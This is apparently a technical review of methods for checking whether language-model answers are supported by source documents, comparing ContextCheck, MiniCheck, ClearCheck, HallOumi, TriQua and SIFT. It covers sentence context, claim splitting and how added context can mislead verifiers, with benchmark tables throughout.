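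For the sentence $S_i$, the verifier receives the document, the context $C_i=(S_1,\dots,S_{i-1})$ and $S_i$ itself, with markers around it. It returns one of three labels:

- Attributable: the document supports all the key information in the sentence.
- Not Attributable: the document lacks some of that information.
- Contradicted: the document conflicts with some of it.

The prompt has a rule, much like Zhang and colleagues', that the preceding text is for disambiguation and "NEVER factual evidence". The verifier doesn't receive the user's question or any later sentences. It also doesn't split sentences into claims, so a whole sentence fails if one detail is unsupported.

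### Reading one sentence or the whole response

Many small faithfulness verifiers read one sentence at a time. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) trained a model with 770 million parameters to decide whether a document supports a sentence. It was almost as accurate as GPT-4 at less than a four-hundredth of the cost. They state that this approach assumes each sentence can be checked without the ones before it, and suggest decontextualization where the assumption fails.

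Tang and colleagues also tested that remedy by having GPT-4 rewrite sentences from seven of their ten datasets to stand alone, which changed between 11% and 57% of the sentences in each. Average accuracy over all ten datasets stayed at 75.3% with GPT-4 as the verifier and fell by 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points with the three MiniCheck models. They suggest that a verifier can often infer what a pronoun refers to because the document is about the same thing as the sentence. They still expect rewriting to matter when a program has to search for the document.

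*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces ClearCheck, an 8-billion-parameter verifier that also reads one sentence at a time. ClearCheck's training data combines 57,000 examples from ANLI, a collection of difficult entailment problems, with 25,200 synthetic examples that require facts from several documents. To build their benchmark, Seo and colleagues had a model read each statement without its document and discarded those it labeled ambiguous or unverifiable, such as "This is not considered overpopulation." This removed about 42% of the examples. The filter makes the labels cleaner but also removes many of the sentences that would expose the weakness of a one-sentence verifier.

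HallOumi (Oumi, 2025), a model of the same size, reads the document and the whole response together. It labels every sentence, cites the relevant parts of the document and explains each label. According to Oumi, many examples in existing benchmarks make no sense because they were cut out of longer texts without enough context. HallOumi gets all the context that ContextCheck gets, plus the later sentences. Yin and colleagues object that judging everything at once may make it less precise about individual sentences.

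### Building the training data

Existing training sets contained few sentences that depend on earlier ones, so Yin and colleagues had language models write some. The models worked from transcripts of NPR and CNN interviews (MediaSum) and city council meetings (MeetingBank), where a pronoun can be ambiguous because there are several speakers. A model picked three topics from each transcript. Six models then wrote summaries of one to seven sentences on those topics, with instructions to use pronouns and link the sentences closely.

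GPT-4.1 selected the context-dependent sentences. The prompt defines a sentence as context-dependent if it contains a reference that can't be resolved from the document alone. In one of the prompt's examples, the document describes a heart specialist, Dr. Wilson, and a brain specialist, Dr. Chen. The sentence "He has made significant contributions to cardiac medicine" depends on context because "He" could be either doctor. But a sentence about "the trace" found at a crime scene doesn't depend on context if the document mentions only one trace. Rashkin and colleagues' annotators, who judged clarity before seeing the document, would have needed the preceding text in both cases.

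Next, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 each labelled the selected sentences, given the document and the preceding sentences. Yin and colleagues say they kept only the sentences on which all three agreed, although in their appendix they describe the step as a majority vote. For the test sets, they added GPT-5 and required all four models to agree.

The 96,000 training samples come from three sources:

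| Source | Samples | Who labelled them | Preceding sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of interviews and council meetings | 6,000 | Three language models | Needed for every sample |
| RAGTruth, a collection of model responses with marked errors | 8,000 | Human annotators | Needed for at least one sentence per response |
| ClearCheck's training data | 82,000 | Existing labels, rechecked by language models | None |

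Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 rechecked ClearCheck's labels. One argued for the existing label, while the other chose a label without seeing the existing one. GPT-5 settled any disagreement. ClearCheck's data makes up 85% of ContextCheck's training samples, so most of the training used single sentences with no context.

Yin and colleagues trained two versions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same base model as ClearCheck and HallOumi. ContextCheck-Direct gives only a label. ContextCheck-CoT (for "chain of thought") first writes down how it resolved any references, then plans its checks, compares the sentence with the document and gives a label.

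The written reasoning can reveal when the verifier has improperly used evidence to interpret a sentence. In one example, a response about the Miami Dolphins discusses a possible trade for Chase Young or Montez Sweat, then says that "the five-year-younger player" has five sacks, compared with Emmanuel Ogbah's 2.5. ContextCheck-CoT took this to mean Young and accepted the sentence, which is a reasonable verdict. But none of the preceding sentences mentions anyone's age. The model found that information in the document, and its output records that it used both the document and the preceding sentences, although the prompt allows only the latter at that step.

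### The scores

Yin and colleagues mainly report Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for all labels. A label's F1 is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall. Precision is the share of the verifier's uses of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of the sentences deserving the label that receive it. For scoring, they merge "Not Attributable" and "Contradicted" into one label, which leaves two labels in total.

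A verifier can't get a high Macro F1 by always choosing the more common label. In the test set Context_RAGTruth, 528 of the 654 sentences are faithful. A verifier that accepted every sentence would be right 81% of the time, but its Macro F1 would be only 44.7, the average of an F1 of 89.3 for faithful sentences and 0 for unfaithful ones.

The table shows the results on the three context-dependent test sets. The MiniCheck model is a later version with 7 billion parameters.

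| Verifier | Context_MediaSum (623 sentences) | Context_MeetingBank (233) | Context_RAGTruth (654) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 78.3 | 71.6 | 76.1 |
| ClearCheck | 68.6 | 61.7 | 76.5 |
| HallOumi | 80.1 | 79.7 | 76.9 |
| ContextCheck-Direct | 91.4 | 92.2 | 83.6 |
| ContextCheck-CoT | 88.0 | 88.5 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.7 | 89.9 | 85.1 |

ContextCheck-Direct beats the best comparable model by 11.3 points on Context_MediaSum and 12.5 on Context_MeetingBank. On Context_RAGTruth, the only one of the three sets with human labels, it leads by only 4.1 points over LettuceDetect, a verifier of a different design that scored 79.5. GPT-4.1 is a poor baseline for the first two sets because it was one of the four models whose agreement decided the labels.

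Those labels seem reliable. Three people checked 120 of them, and their majority verdict matched 118. However, the test sets contain none of the sentences the four models disagreed on, and those were probably the hardest.

ContextCheck also did well in medicine, a field it had not been trained on. On 629 context-dependent sentences from the MedHallu data set, the Direct version scored 91.4, while the best comparable model, ClearCheck, scored 81.4.

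On 14 ordinary data sets, mostly made up of single sentences, the advantage almost disappears. ContextCheck-CoT averaged 73.5, ContextCheck-Direct 73.2 and ClearCheck 72.8. Better training labels and written reasoning may explain most of this difference. When Yin and colleagues trained the CoT version only on ClearCheck's rechecked data, it averaged 73.3.

Yin and colleagues used one of the 14 sets, which consists of three-sentence news summaries, to test whether judging sentences separately helps. ContextCheck-Direct scored 67.7 when it judged each summary as a unit and 68.5 when it judged the sentences one by one, passing a summary only if every sentence passed. The gain is small, and the test doesn't resolve the question about HallOumi, which also labels each sentence separately.

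### Requiring the right verdict on both wordings

The scores on the context-dependent sets use a stricter rule than usual. GPT-5 rewrote each sentence so that its references were explicit, and the verifier judged both versions. The verifier is scored as correct on a sentence only if both verdicts match the correct label.

The rule is meant to exclude lucky guesses. One summary said that "healthcare workers across both states", meaning New York and New Jersey, reported severe shortages of equipment. The transcript described shortages across the country, and the correct label was "Not Attributable". ClearCheck rejected the original sentence, which an ordinary score would count as a success, but the reason it gave was that the transcript did not link the states' actions to the urgency of the crisis. When GPT-5 replaced "both states" with the states' names, ClearCheck accepted the sentence.

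But a verdict can also change because the rewrite altered the claim. Yin and colleagues checked a sample of the rewrites and found that they kept the meaning, but one of their examples changes it. The original sentence says that "This initiative" belongs to a broader effort to create a vibrant community space. The rewrite identifies the initiative as a park landscaping project in Long Beach, but it also adds the size of the grant and drops the words about a vibrant community space. Another verifier, Reasoning-CV, rejected the original partly because the transcript didn't explicitly describe such an effort, then accepted the rewrite. Yin and colleagues attribute the new verdict to the clearer reference, but the missing phrase could explain it just as well.

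On Context_MeetingBank, the three ways of scoring gave these results:

| Verifier | Original sentences | Rewritten sentences | Both must be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 73.4 | 76.2 | 71.6 |
| ClearCheck | 68.4 | 68.0 | 61.7 |
| HallOumi | 80.1 | 79.8 | 79.7 |
| ContextCheck-Direct | 95.0 | 93.5 | 92.2 |
| ContextCheck-CoT | 93.3 | 89.7 | 88.5 |

ContextCheck's lead is slightly larger on the original sentences, so it doesn't depend on the stricter rule. On Context_MediaSum, the rule widens the gap between ContextCheck's two versions from less than a point (92.5 and 91.6 on the original sentences) to 3.4 points, so written reasoning seems to make the verdict more sensitive to wording. But written reasoning helped on CoverBench, a set of complex claims that often involve tables and arithmetic, where the CoT version scored 69.5 and the Direct version 63.9. In one case, only the CoT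 version correctly added three cash flows to confirm a net change of −312.

### How much of the lead comes from context

The verifiers compared with ContextCheck hardly improved when GPT-5 wrote the missing references into the sentences, which suggests that lack of context was not the main reason they did badly. MiniCheck gained 2.8 points on Context_MeetingBank and 0.4 on Context_MediaSum, while ClearCheck lost 0.4 on both. With every reference spelled out, MiniCheck was still 17 points behind ContextCheck-Direct on Context_MeetingBank.

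Yin and colleagues conclude instead that ClearCheck relies heavily on rewriting, citing a drop in its score from 79.8 on the rewritten sentences to 61.7 under the stricter rule. But in their chart, 79.8 is HallOumi's score. ClearCheck scores 68.0 on the rewritten sentences, slightly below its score on the original ones.

They measured the effect of context more directly by training and testing versions of ContextCheck that never saw the preceding sentences. Scores fell on all three data sets. On Context_MeetingBank, the Direct version fell from 92.2 to 88.6, or roughly eight of the 233 sentences. It was still 8.9 points ahead of HallOumi, which had read the whole response, so about 70% of its original lead must have come from something other than the preceding sentences. On Context_MediaSum, the CoT version fell from 88.0 to 83.7, which removed just over half of its smaller lead over HallOumi.

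The rest of the lead probably comes largely from training on the same kind of material as the test sets. The first two test sets use new transcripts, but Yin and colleagues produced the summaries and labels in almost the same way as for training. ContextCheck therefore learned what these labellers count as unfaithful, such as an opinion that isn't in the document, while the other verifiers learned from differently labelled data. ContextCheck's training also included part of RAGTruth. The medical test suggests that some of the improvement carries over to new material, but Yin and colleagues did not report how the version without context performed on it.

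The kinds of error in the test set help explain how a verifier can score 88.6 without context on sentences chosen because they depend on it. In Context_MeetingBank, 32% of the unfaithful sentences contained an invented process, purpose or explanation, and 14% contained an unsupported value judgment. One of Yin and colleagues' examples of such a judgment, "This decision was a wise and fair move", is unfaithful whichever decision it refers to, unless the document makes that judgment itself. Mistaken identities were not among the seven most common errors. A better test of context would contain more sentences like the one about titanium, which is true of one phone and false of the other.

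Other research suggests that the benefit is modest and depends on the text. *Enoki* (2026) describes a system that extracts facts from each sentence and checks them. Replacing pronouns with the names they refer to, before extracting the facts, raised the system's score on RAGTruth from 27.9 to 30.9. On the other test sets, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 1.6, partly because the replacement step sometimes inserted the wrong name.

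Sentences that depend on context are common. In *Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification* (2023), human annotators found that 189 of 468 sentences referred to something in the preceding text. Verifiers performed worse on these sentences than on the others, although the two sets of sentences may also have differed in other ways.

Context could matter more in open-web fact-checking than in Yin and colleagues' tests, because a system like SAFE starts without a document that would limit what a pronoun can refer to. ContextCheck could replace SAFE's rating step, but another program would still have to use the context to write the search queries.

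### Cost compared with resolving references first

Yin and colleagues also compared ContextCheck with a two-step method in which FastCoref, a small model with 90.5 million parameters, first replaced pronouns and similar references, and ClearCheck then judged each sentence. On one graphics processor, the two-step method took 340 seconds for the 623 sentences of Context_MediaSum and scored 72.4. ContextCheck-Direct took 317 seconds and scored 91.4. ContextCheck-CoT took longer, 480 seconds, because it writes out its reasoning. Having a large language model rewrite every sentence before verification would double the number of model calls.

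The times show that reading the context adds little or no delay. The scores are less informative because the comparison changes both the verifier and the way it gets its context. A fairer test would combine FastCoref with the version of ContextCheck trained without context.

HallOumi may need less compute for long responses because it reads the document once and labels every sentence, whereas ContextCheck needs a separate call for each sentence, with the whole document in the input each time. Yin and colleagues did not include HallOumi in the timing test.

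### Missing qualifiers

ContextCheck often fails to catch sentences that drop a condition or limit of scope. The Direct version caught only 45.7% of the sentences whose main error was a dropped or altered qualifier, the best result of the six verifiers compared, across all the ordinary and context-dependent data sets except the medical one. In an example from one of Yin and colleagues' prompts, the document reports positive results in some clinical trials with middle-aged patients, but the sentence says only that the medication "has shown positive results in clinical trials".

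Whether such a sentence is misleading can depend on its context. If the response had already said that all the trials involved middle-aged patients, the sentence would not need to repeat the limit. A verifier that reads the preceding sentences could in principle take this into account, but Yin and colleagues did not test this separately.

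## Checking the parts of a claim against the whole claim

ContextCheck gives each sentence a single verdict, which doesn't show which detail failed. Two systems from 2026 split claims to locate such errors while trying to keep the parts connected. TriQua attaches conditions to the statement they limit and scores each one separately. SIFT, the system described in *The Warrant Gap*, checks the parts first and then compares the verdict with the full claim. The simplest alternative, not splitting the claim, often works best on short claims.

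### A statement with its conditions attached

The main example in *TriQua* is a two-sentence text stating that France is in Europe and that its population is 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding the overseas departments. VeriScore's extractor turns each sentence into one claim. RefChecker produces four subject-relation-object triples. One of them gives France's population as 64.5 million without the date or the exclusion, so a page that counts the overseas departments would contradict it.

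TriQua stores the statement about Europe as a plain triple. For the statement about population, it uses a core triple (France, has population of, 64.5 million) with two qualifiers, one for the year and one for the exclusion. Qualifiers can also give a place, cause, order of events or source. Each must modify the core triple and not another qualifier.

The program searches for the core and its qualifiers together, and the verifier judges them together. If the evidence doesn't support the whole fact, the verifier lists the parts that failed. Each core and each qualifier then counts as one unit, so a fact with $m$ qualifiers has $m+1$ units. The score is

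$$\text{TriQuaScore}=\frac{\text{number of supported units}}{\text{total number of units}}$$

with repeated units counted once. The text about France has four units. If only the year is wrong, it scores 75%, whereas VeriScore's method gives 50% because the whole population claim fails.

It isn't always clear which part of a claim is wrong. Suppose an answer includes the claim that the instrument maker Weiss had 40 employees in 2004, but the evidence shows 30 employees in 2004 and 40 in 2009. The verifier could mark either the number or the year as wrong. Either way, the answer gets half credit for a false statement.

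### Agreement with human scores

The researchers tested the score on 157 of the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues' annotators had checked. These are the results with the largest Qwen3.5 model, including two versions of TriQua with one feature removed:

| Method | Correlation with human scores | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 0.892 | 8.47 |
| VeriScore | 0.878 | 8.95 |
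| TriQua | 0.893 | 8.21 |
| TriQua, no partial credit | 0.882 | 9.20 |
| TriQua, repeated units counted each time | 0.891 | 8.50 |

TriQua had the lowest average error with all five models tested, but its lead over VeriScore was less than one percentage point. RefChecker ranked the biographies better with three of the five.

Without partial credit, TriQua's error was larger than VeriScore's with every model. Its advantage over VeriScore therefore comes from partial credit, not from extracting better claims. The human scores also favour partial credit, because they are shares of atomic claims.

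Counting each repeated unit only once helps for the same reason. In the example about Ronaldo's two trophies with Corinthians, TriQua attaches the club to both trophies. Removing the duplicate leaves three units, one for each piece of information in the sentence.

### Checking the verdict against the full claim

SIFT splits a claim by asking who, what, when, where, why and how. It reaches a verdict in four steps:

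1. The model selects the questions that the claim answers.
2. For each question, it copies any words from the evidence that support or contradict that part of the claim.
3. The program combines these results into a first verdict.
4. The model checks the evidence against the full claim. A passage that supports the full claim can turn a rejection into "supported", and a passage that contradicts it can turn "supported" into "refuted". Otherwise, the first verdict stands.

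The last step matters because every part of a false claim can match something in the evidence. One example is the claim "Anna Weiss left the instrument maker Weiss in 2004". One page names Anna as a founder, and another reports that Clara left in 2004. The first page matches "who" and the second matches "what" and "when", but neither shows that Anna left. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covers for when splitting a claim into atomic parts preserves its truth.

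The researchers also measure whether the evidence a system cites actually supports the claim. They call the cited evidence a warrant, a term from argumentation theory, and define the Warranted Supports Proportion (WSP) as

$$\text{WSP}=\frac{|\{i\in S:\hat{w}_i\text{ entails }c_i\}|}{|S|}$$

Here $S$ is the set of claims the system labelled "supported", $c_i$ is a claim and $\hat{w}_i$ is the evidence cited for it. A separate model classifies whether the evidence entails the claim. If a system labels 100 claims "supported" and its cited evidence entails 60 of them, its WSP is 60%. A claim labelled "supported" without usable evidence counts as a failure.

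WSP can reveal when a system reaches a correct verdict for the wrong reason. In one of the paper's examples, a system labels a claim correctly but cites a passage about a different date. On one data set, Llama 3.1 8B reached 67.4% accuracy when it judged claims directly, but its WSP was only 29.7%. A system can raise its WSP by accepting fewer claims, so the researchers report accuracy alongside WSP.

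The entailment model was compared with human labels on 2,036 claims that SIFT had accepted. It confirmed 79% of the claims that humans had labelled supported and 5.6% of the others. WSP can therefore be low partly because the model missed some good evidence. The test used single sentences chosen by people as evidence, so the model may be less reliable on passages from the web.

### Fixed questions caused much of the loss

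Accuracy dropped most when Gemma2-9B, a small open model, judged 1,000 claims from FEVER, a data set in which one sentence is usually enough to settle a claim. The researchers also tried splitting these claims into atomic claims, with and without the full claim as context.

| Method | Accuracy | WSP |
|---|---|---|
| Direct checking | 88.7% | 49.7% |
| Six questions only | 61.1% | 50.5% |
| Six questions, then the full claim (SIFT) | 78.7% | 59.3% |
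| Atomic claims | 93.3% | 68.1% |
| Atomic claims, with the full claim as context | 94.4% | 62.2% |

Checking the full claim recovered 17.6 of the 27.6 percentage points of accuracy lost by splitting it into questions. The main experiment tested three models on four data sets. Splitting claims into questions reduced accuracy in ten of the 12 combinations, and checking the full claim recovered 53% of the total loss. By the published accuracies, this share ranged from 21% for Llama 3.1 8B to 77% for Qwen3-4B. SIFT was still less accurate than direct checking in eight of the 12 combinations, though its WSP was higher in 11.

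SIFT's last step is close to direct checking, since the model receives the full claim and all the evidence. Some of the recovery may come from a direct check overruling a poor first verdict. The paper does not report how well this step works without the earlier ones.

The results for atomic claims show that the fixed questions, not splitting itself, caused the large loss on FEVER. A short claim may contain only one or two facts, so forcing it into several slots produces fragments. Atomic splitting beat direct checking in six of the 12 combinations, and its worst loss was 7.4 percentage points. The researchers kept the six questions because a later stage of their system uses them to detect support patched together from several documents.

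The last row of the table shows a form of context-aware verification, tested against correct labels. Giving the verifier the full claim raised accuracy in nine of the 12 combinations, and the average gain across all 12 was 2.0 points. The largest gains were on SciFact, which had fewer than 200 claims. But the verifier also accepted more claims, and WSP fell in 11 combinations. As with DnDScore, the context seems to have both corrected some verdicts and made the verifier more lenient.

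### Direct checking often wins on short claims

TriQua faced a similar comparison on CLEARFACTS, the benchmark that Seo and colleagues filtered to exclude ambiguous claims. It contains 1,590 short claims, each with evidence supplied. In direct checking, the model judged the original claim in one step. The scores are macro-F1:

| Model | Direct checking | TriQua | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 86.2 | 85.9 | 83.6 |
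| Qwen3.5, 122 billion | 87.6 | 83.5 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | 86.2 | 82.7 | 82.3 |
| GLM-5 | 83.7 | 81.9 | 81.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 86.2 | 82.3 | 82.2 |

Direct checking scored highest with every model, although TriQua almost matched it with the largest Qwen model.

One reason is that TriQua rejects the whole claim if any part fails. Suppose a true claim has four parts and the verifier correctly accepts each one 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will accept all four only 81% of the time. With the 122-billion-parameter model, direct checking accepted 80.8% of the supported claims and TriQua only 73.4%. Both methods rejected about 96% of the unsupported claims.

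Some of those rejections may have been right. The researchers examined 50 claims that the benchmark and direct checking marked as supported but TriQua did not. They attributed 23 of these disagreements to flaws in the original claim or its label, such as an unsupported modifier, and 20 to TriQua being too strict about paraphrase or inference. Direct checking may therefore have scored well partly because it missed the same details as the people who labelled the claims. But the sample included only cases where direct checking agreed with the benchmark, so it couldn't reveal incorrect labels that raised TriQua's score.

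### Why splitting can make verdicts worse

In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) had already found that splitting helps some verifiers and harms others. They tested several ways of splitting text, using the same search and verification procedure for split and unsplit text. Some of their results are below. Balanced accuracy is the average of two accuracies, one on supported texts and one on unsupported texts, so guessing gives about 50%.

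| Text | Verifier | Not split | FActScore's method | VeriScore's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single Wikipedia claims (WiCE) | AlignScore | 54.8% | 56.9% | 52.2% |
| Single Wikipedia claims (WiCE) | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 71.1% | 74.7% |
| ChatGPT answers (FELM) | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 56.3% | 59.0% |
| ChatGPT answers (FELM) | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 57.9% | 67.3% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting claims generally helps weaker verifiers and harms stronger ones. The table shows exceptions, such as the gain for GPT-4o-mini with VeriScore's method. Still, the results on CLEARFACTS suggest that the problem persists for short claims even with stronger models.

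They also examined cases where the verifier was right about the original text but wrong after splitting. They found four types of error:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Omission | A sentence blames France's cancellation of Pakistani visas on Imran Khan's criticism of Emmanuel Macron. The claims keep the cancellations but drop the cause. |
| Ambiguity | A sentence about tuberculosis becomes "The bacterium was discovered in 1882". |
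| Over-decomposition | An answer about a fighter jet produces the claim "I am an AI language model". |
| Changed meaning | A sentence naming Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal as founders of the World Bank becomes claims that they did not found it. |

The last error is especially harmful because a false sentence has produced true claims. Even a perfect verifier would then accept it.

When a model used descriptions of these errors to revise the claims, FActScore's method improved from 57.9% to 67.0% on FELM with GPT-4o-mini. That was slightly better than not splitting. However, the revision prompt also let the model leave clear text unsplit, so some of the gain may come from splitting less.

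Hu and colleagues explain the mixed results as a trade-off. Let $A(k)$ be the verifier's accuracy on text of complexity $k$, with $k_o$ for the original text and $k_d$ for its simpler parts. The accuracy without and with splitting is then

$$A_{\text{whole}}=A(k_o)(1-e_r)$$

$$A_{\text{split}}=A(k_d)(1-E_d)(1-E_r)$$

where $e_r$ is the error from one search, $E_r$ is the accumulated error from several searches, and $E_d$ is the error from splitting. Suppose these are 5%, 10% and 5%. A weak verifier that is 60% accurate on whole claims and 85% accurate on parts improves from 57% to 73%. A strong verifier that is 90% accurate on whole claims and 95% accurate on parts falls from 86% to 81%.

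These figures are invented, and Hu and colleagues did not measure the error terms separately. The formula also leaves out how the program combines the verdicts on the parts, and TriQua lost some of its accuracy at that step.

### Evidence matched to each part

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, examined whether the choice of evidence could explain the mixed results. They took 399 complex claims from tweets about breaking news and split them into 1,169 parts. Human annotators labelled each part and marked the passages that settled it. Qwen3-14B then judged the original claims with different combinations of this material:

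| Material given with the claim | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All the evidence | 0.564 |
| Parts with correct labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Parts with correct labels, matched evidence for each | 0.627 |
| Parts without labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.581 |
| Parts without labels, matched evidence for each | 0.549 |

The only statistically significant gain over direct checking came with matched evidence, when the model had also received the correct label for every part. Without the labels, matched evidence gave the lowest score. The study therefore supports the conclusion that splitting a claim helped when people had both found the right evidence for each part and judged the part correctly, which is narrower than its title suggests.

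Akhter and colleagues also tested labels predicted by Qwen3-14B on a smaller set. The score was 0.596 with matched evidence and 0.434 with repeated evidence. Matching therefore seems to limit the damage from wrong labels, though people still did the matching.

On two other data sets, the model received the parts of each claim without labels or matched evidence. Its score fell from 0.755 to 0.688 on MMM-Fact and barely changed on COVID-Fact.

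The verdict on a claim can differ from the verdicts on its parts. For example, one tweet reported that a Germanwings plane carrying 148 people had crashed in southern France on its way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. According to the evidence, the plane carried 150, so one of the tweet's four parts was false. The data set still labels the tweet true, and Akhter and colleagues explain that the number was less important than the crash. A program that required every part to be true would reject the tweet.

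Checking a claim against too little text can also cause errors when the evidence is spread across several passages. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a system that checks each claim against small sections of the retrieved text, then against all of it. The second check restores evidence missing from the small sections, but it can't restore words that the claim lost when the system split the answer into claims.

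### Long texts and open search

Direct checking may do less well on a long answer when the program has to search the web for evidence. On CLEARFACTS, one wrongly rejected part changes the verdict on the whole claim. A wrong rejection matters less in a score based on the share of supported claims, where it lowers the score of a 40-claim answer by 2.5 percentage points. Zheng and colleagues point out that checking a long answer requires a verdict on every claim, whereas in question answering all the searches serve one final answer.

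Hu and colleagues tested the effect of text length by combining one to nine sentences from Bing Chat answers. For a single sentence, F1 was 0.94 without splitting and 0.85 when a model split the sentence into nine parts. For nine sentences, F1 was 0.62 without splitting, 0.73 with six parts and 0.62 again with nine. Long texts therefore benefited from splitting, but into pieces larger than atomic claims.

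Another of their tests gives weaker support. When they added the preceding sentences to each WiCE claim, MiniCheck's balanced accuracy without splitting fell from 80.0% to 55.5%, and splitting improved on this by at most one point. They kept the original labels, some of which may have been wrong for the longer text because the added sentences contained further statements.

Splitting a claim may also help in open search, because separate queries can find evidence that one query for the whole claim would miss. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) reports that queries about different aspects of a claim covered it better and returned fewer pages that merely shared its wording. But a model wrote those queries after reading professional fact-checkers' explanations of their verdicts, which a program checking a new claim would not have. The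 tests of TriQua's verdicts on CLEARFACTS did not involve search.

More searches can also bring in more misleading pages. Hu and colleagues used Google to check complete Bing Chat answers, with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Balanced accuracy was 54.6% without splitting the answers into claims, 54.2% with VeriScore's splitting method and 49.6% with FActScore's, which produced an average of 58 claims per answer. All three results are close to guessing. The labelling may partly explain the low scores. An answer was labelled unsupported only if evidence refuted one of its claims, but the verifier could also reject a claim for lack of evidence.

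Checking every sentence separately would still miss some contradictions between sentences. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) points out that two groups of claims can each be consistent but contradict each other. An answer might give 1998 as the year Weiss was founded and later mention its twentieth anniversary in 2004. Both statements could pass if the search finds a different unreliable page to support each one.

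A program could also split a sentence only to search for evidence on each part, then judge the whole sentence against everything it found, with the surrounding text as context. This would keep the benefit of separate queries without letting one mistaken verdict on a part decide the result. To test this method, researchers would need long answers with a human verdict on each sentence. They would have to compare the method with direct checking and with checking atomic claims, using the same open search for all three.

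## When added context helps and when it misleads

Niwa and colleagues varied the context and the evidence independently for six models. One result was that small models scored lower with added context.

### Three levels of context and four forms of evidence

One benchmark uses questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, such as whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. Two models drawn from a pool of eleven answered each question. Llama 3 8B then split the 170 answers into claims and filled in missing names, times and conditions. Before labelling a claim, three professional annotators read the question, the answer and up to ten web pages from an approved list of domains. After opinions and other uncheckable statements were removed, 1,738 claims remained. The evidence supported 53% of them, refuted 14% and left 32% undecided.

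Each model judged the claims in 12 settings. It received no context, the date of the evidence, or that date together with the user's question and the full answer. As evidence, it received one of the following:

- nothing
- the passage that the annotators had quoted
- up to 6,000 characters from the same page, including that passage
- short extracts from up to ten pages, one of them containing the passage

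The table gives macro-F1. The open models have 8 to 12 billion parameters.

| Evidence | Context | Four open models, average | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| None | Date | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| None | Date, question and answer | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Quoted passage | None | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Quoted passage | Date | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
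| Quoted passage | Date, question and answer | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Longer extract | None | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Longer extract | Date | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Longer extract | Date, question and answer | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Ten pages | None | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Ten pages | Date | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Ten pages | Date, question and answer | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Adding the question and answer lowered the score in all 24 pairings of model and evidence. The open models lost between 0.11 and 0.41. GPT-5.1 lost 0.06 with the quoted passage and less than 0.02 otherwise, and Claude Sonnet 5 always lost less than 0.02. Every open model did worse with the quoted passage and the answer than with neither, scoring not far above the 0.23 that a verifier would get by labelling every claim "supported".

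The date had a much smaller effect. It raised the score in 13 pairings, lowered it in ten and left one unchanged. Without evidence, it lowered the scores of five of the six models, but with the longer extract it raised the scores of five. A date may be more useful when the verifier has a text to compare it with, though most of these changes are too small to confirm this.

The open models lost another 0.05 to 0.11 when they had to find the right passage among ten pages instead of in one long extract, while the two commercial models lost almost nothing. All six models were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones, by 4 to 12 percentage points when they judged claims without context from the longer extract. An average over all claims can therefore understate the error rate on the claims that matter most to the user.

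The claims were already complete, so context could hardly have helped. Two more people relabelled 50 of them using only the claim and the quoted passage, and all the labels agreed on 94%. Context can help more when claims are incomplete. For example, Yin and colleagues measured small gains when their verifier could read the preceding sentences.

### Treating the answer as evidence

Changing "She" to "Anna" in the Weiss example shows how context can mislead. The chatbot now writes, "Anna and Clara Weiss founded the instrument maker Weiss in 1998. Anna left in 2004, when it had 40 employees." The answer is no longer ambiguous, but it is partly wrong, because Clara left, not Anna.

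Suppose a verifier is given the claim "Anna left in 2004" and the whole answer as context. The answer contains the claim word for word, so a verifier that looks for any text agreeing with the claim will find it there and may accept the claim, even though the evidence names Clara instead.

The best evidence that this happens comes from Niwa and colleagues' experiment, in which the open models were biased towards "supported" even though the prompt included a warning that the answer might be wrong. DnDScore's shift towards "true" also suggests this.

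The loss must have come more from the content of the added text than from its length. Replacing the quoted passage with an extract of up to 6,000 characters lowered the open models' scores by 0.03 to 0.12, but adding the question and answer to the passage lowered them by at least 0.31. The answers contained about 11 claims on average, so few can have been much longer than the extract.

Niwa and colleagues always added the question and the answer together, so their results do not show how much harm the question does by itself. They also did not test an answer with the claim's own sentence removed. If the harm comes from seeing the claim repeated, removing that sentence should prevent much of it.

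In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested a related kind of context on somewhat newer models than most earlier studies used. Models judged short answers with and without the reasoning that the answering model wrote first. The judges had no evidence, only their own knowledge. On 500 factual questions, the small model Qwen3-8B answered only 23% correctly.

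In the published figures, Qwen3-8B as a judge accepted half of the wrong answers when it saw only the question and answer, and 86% when it also saw the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, accepted fewer wrong answers when it saw the reasoning (8%, down from 29%), but it also rejected more correct ones (44%, up from 9%). Its overall accuracy still rose from 75.8% to 84.0% because most of the answers were wrong. On a set of mostly correct answers, the same change in behaviour would have lowered its accuracy.

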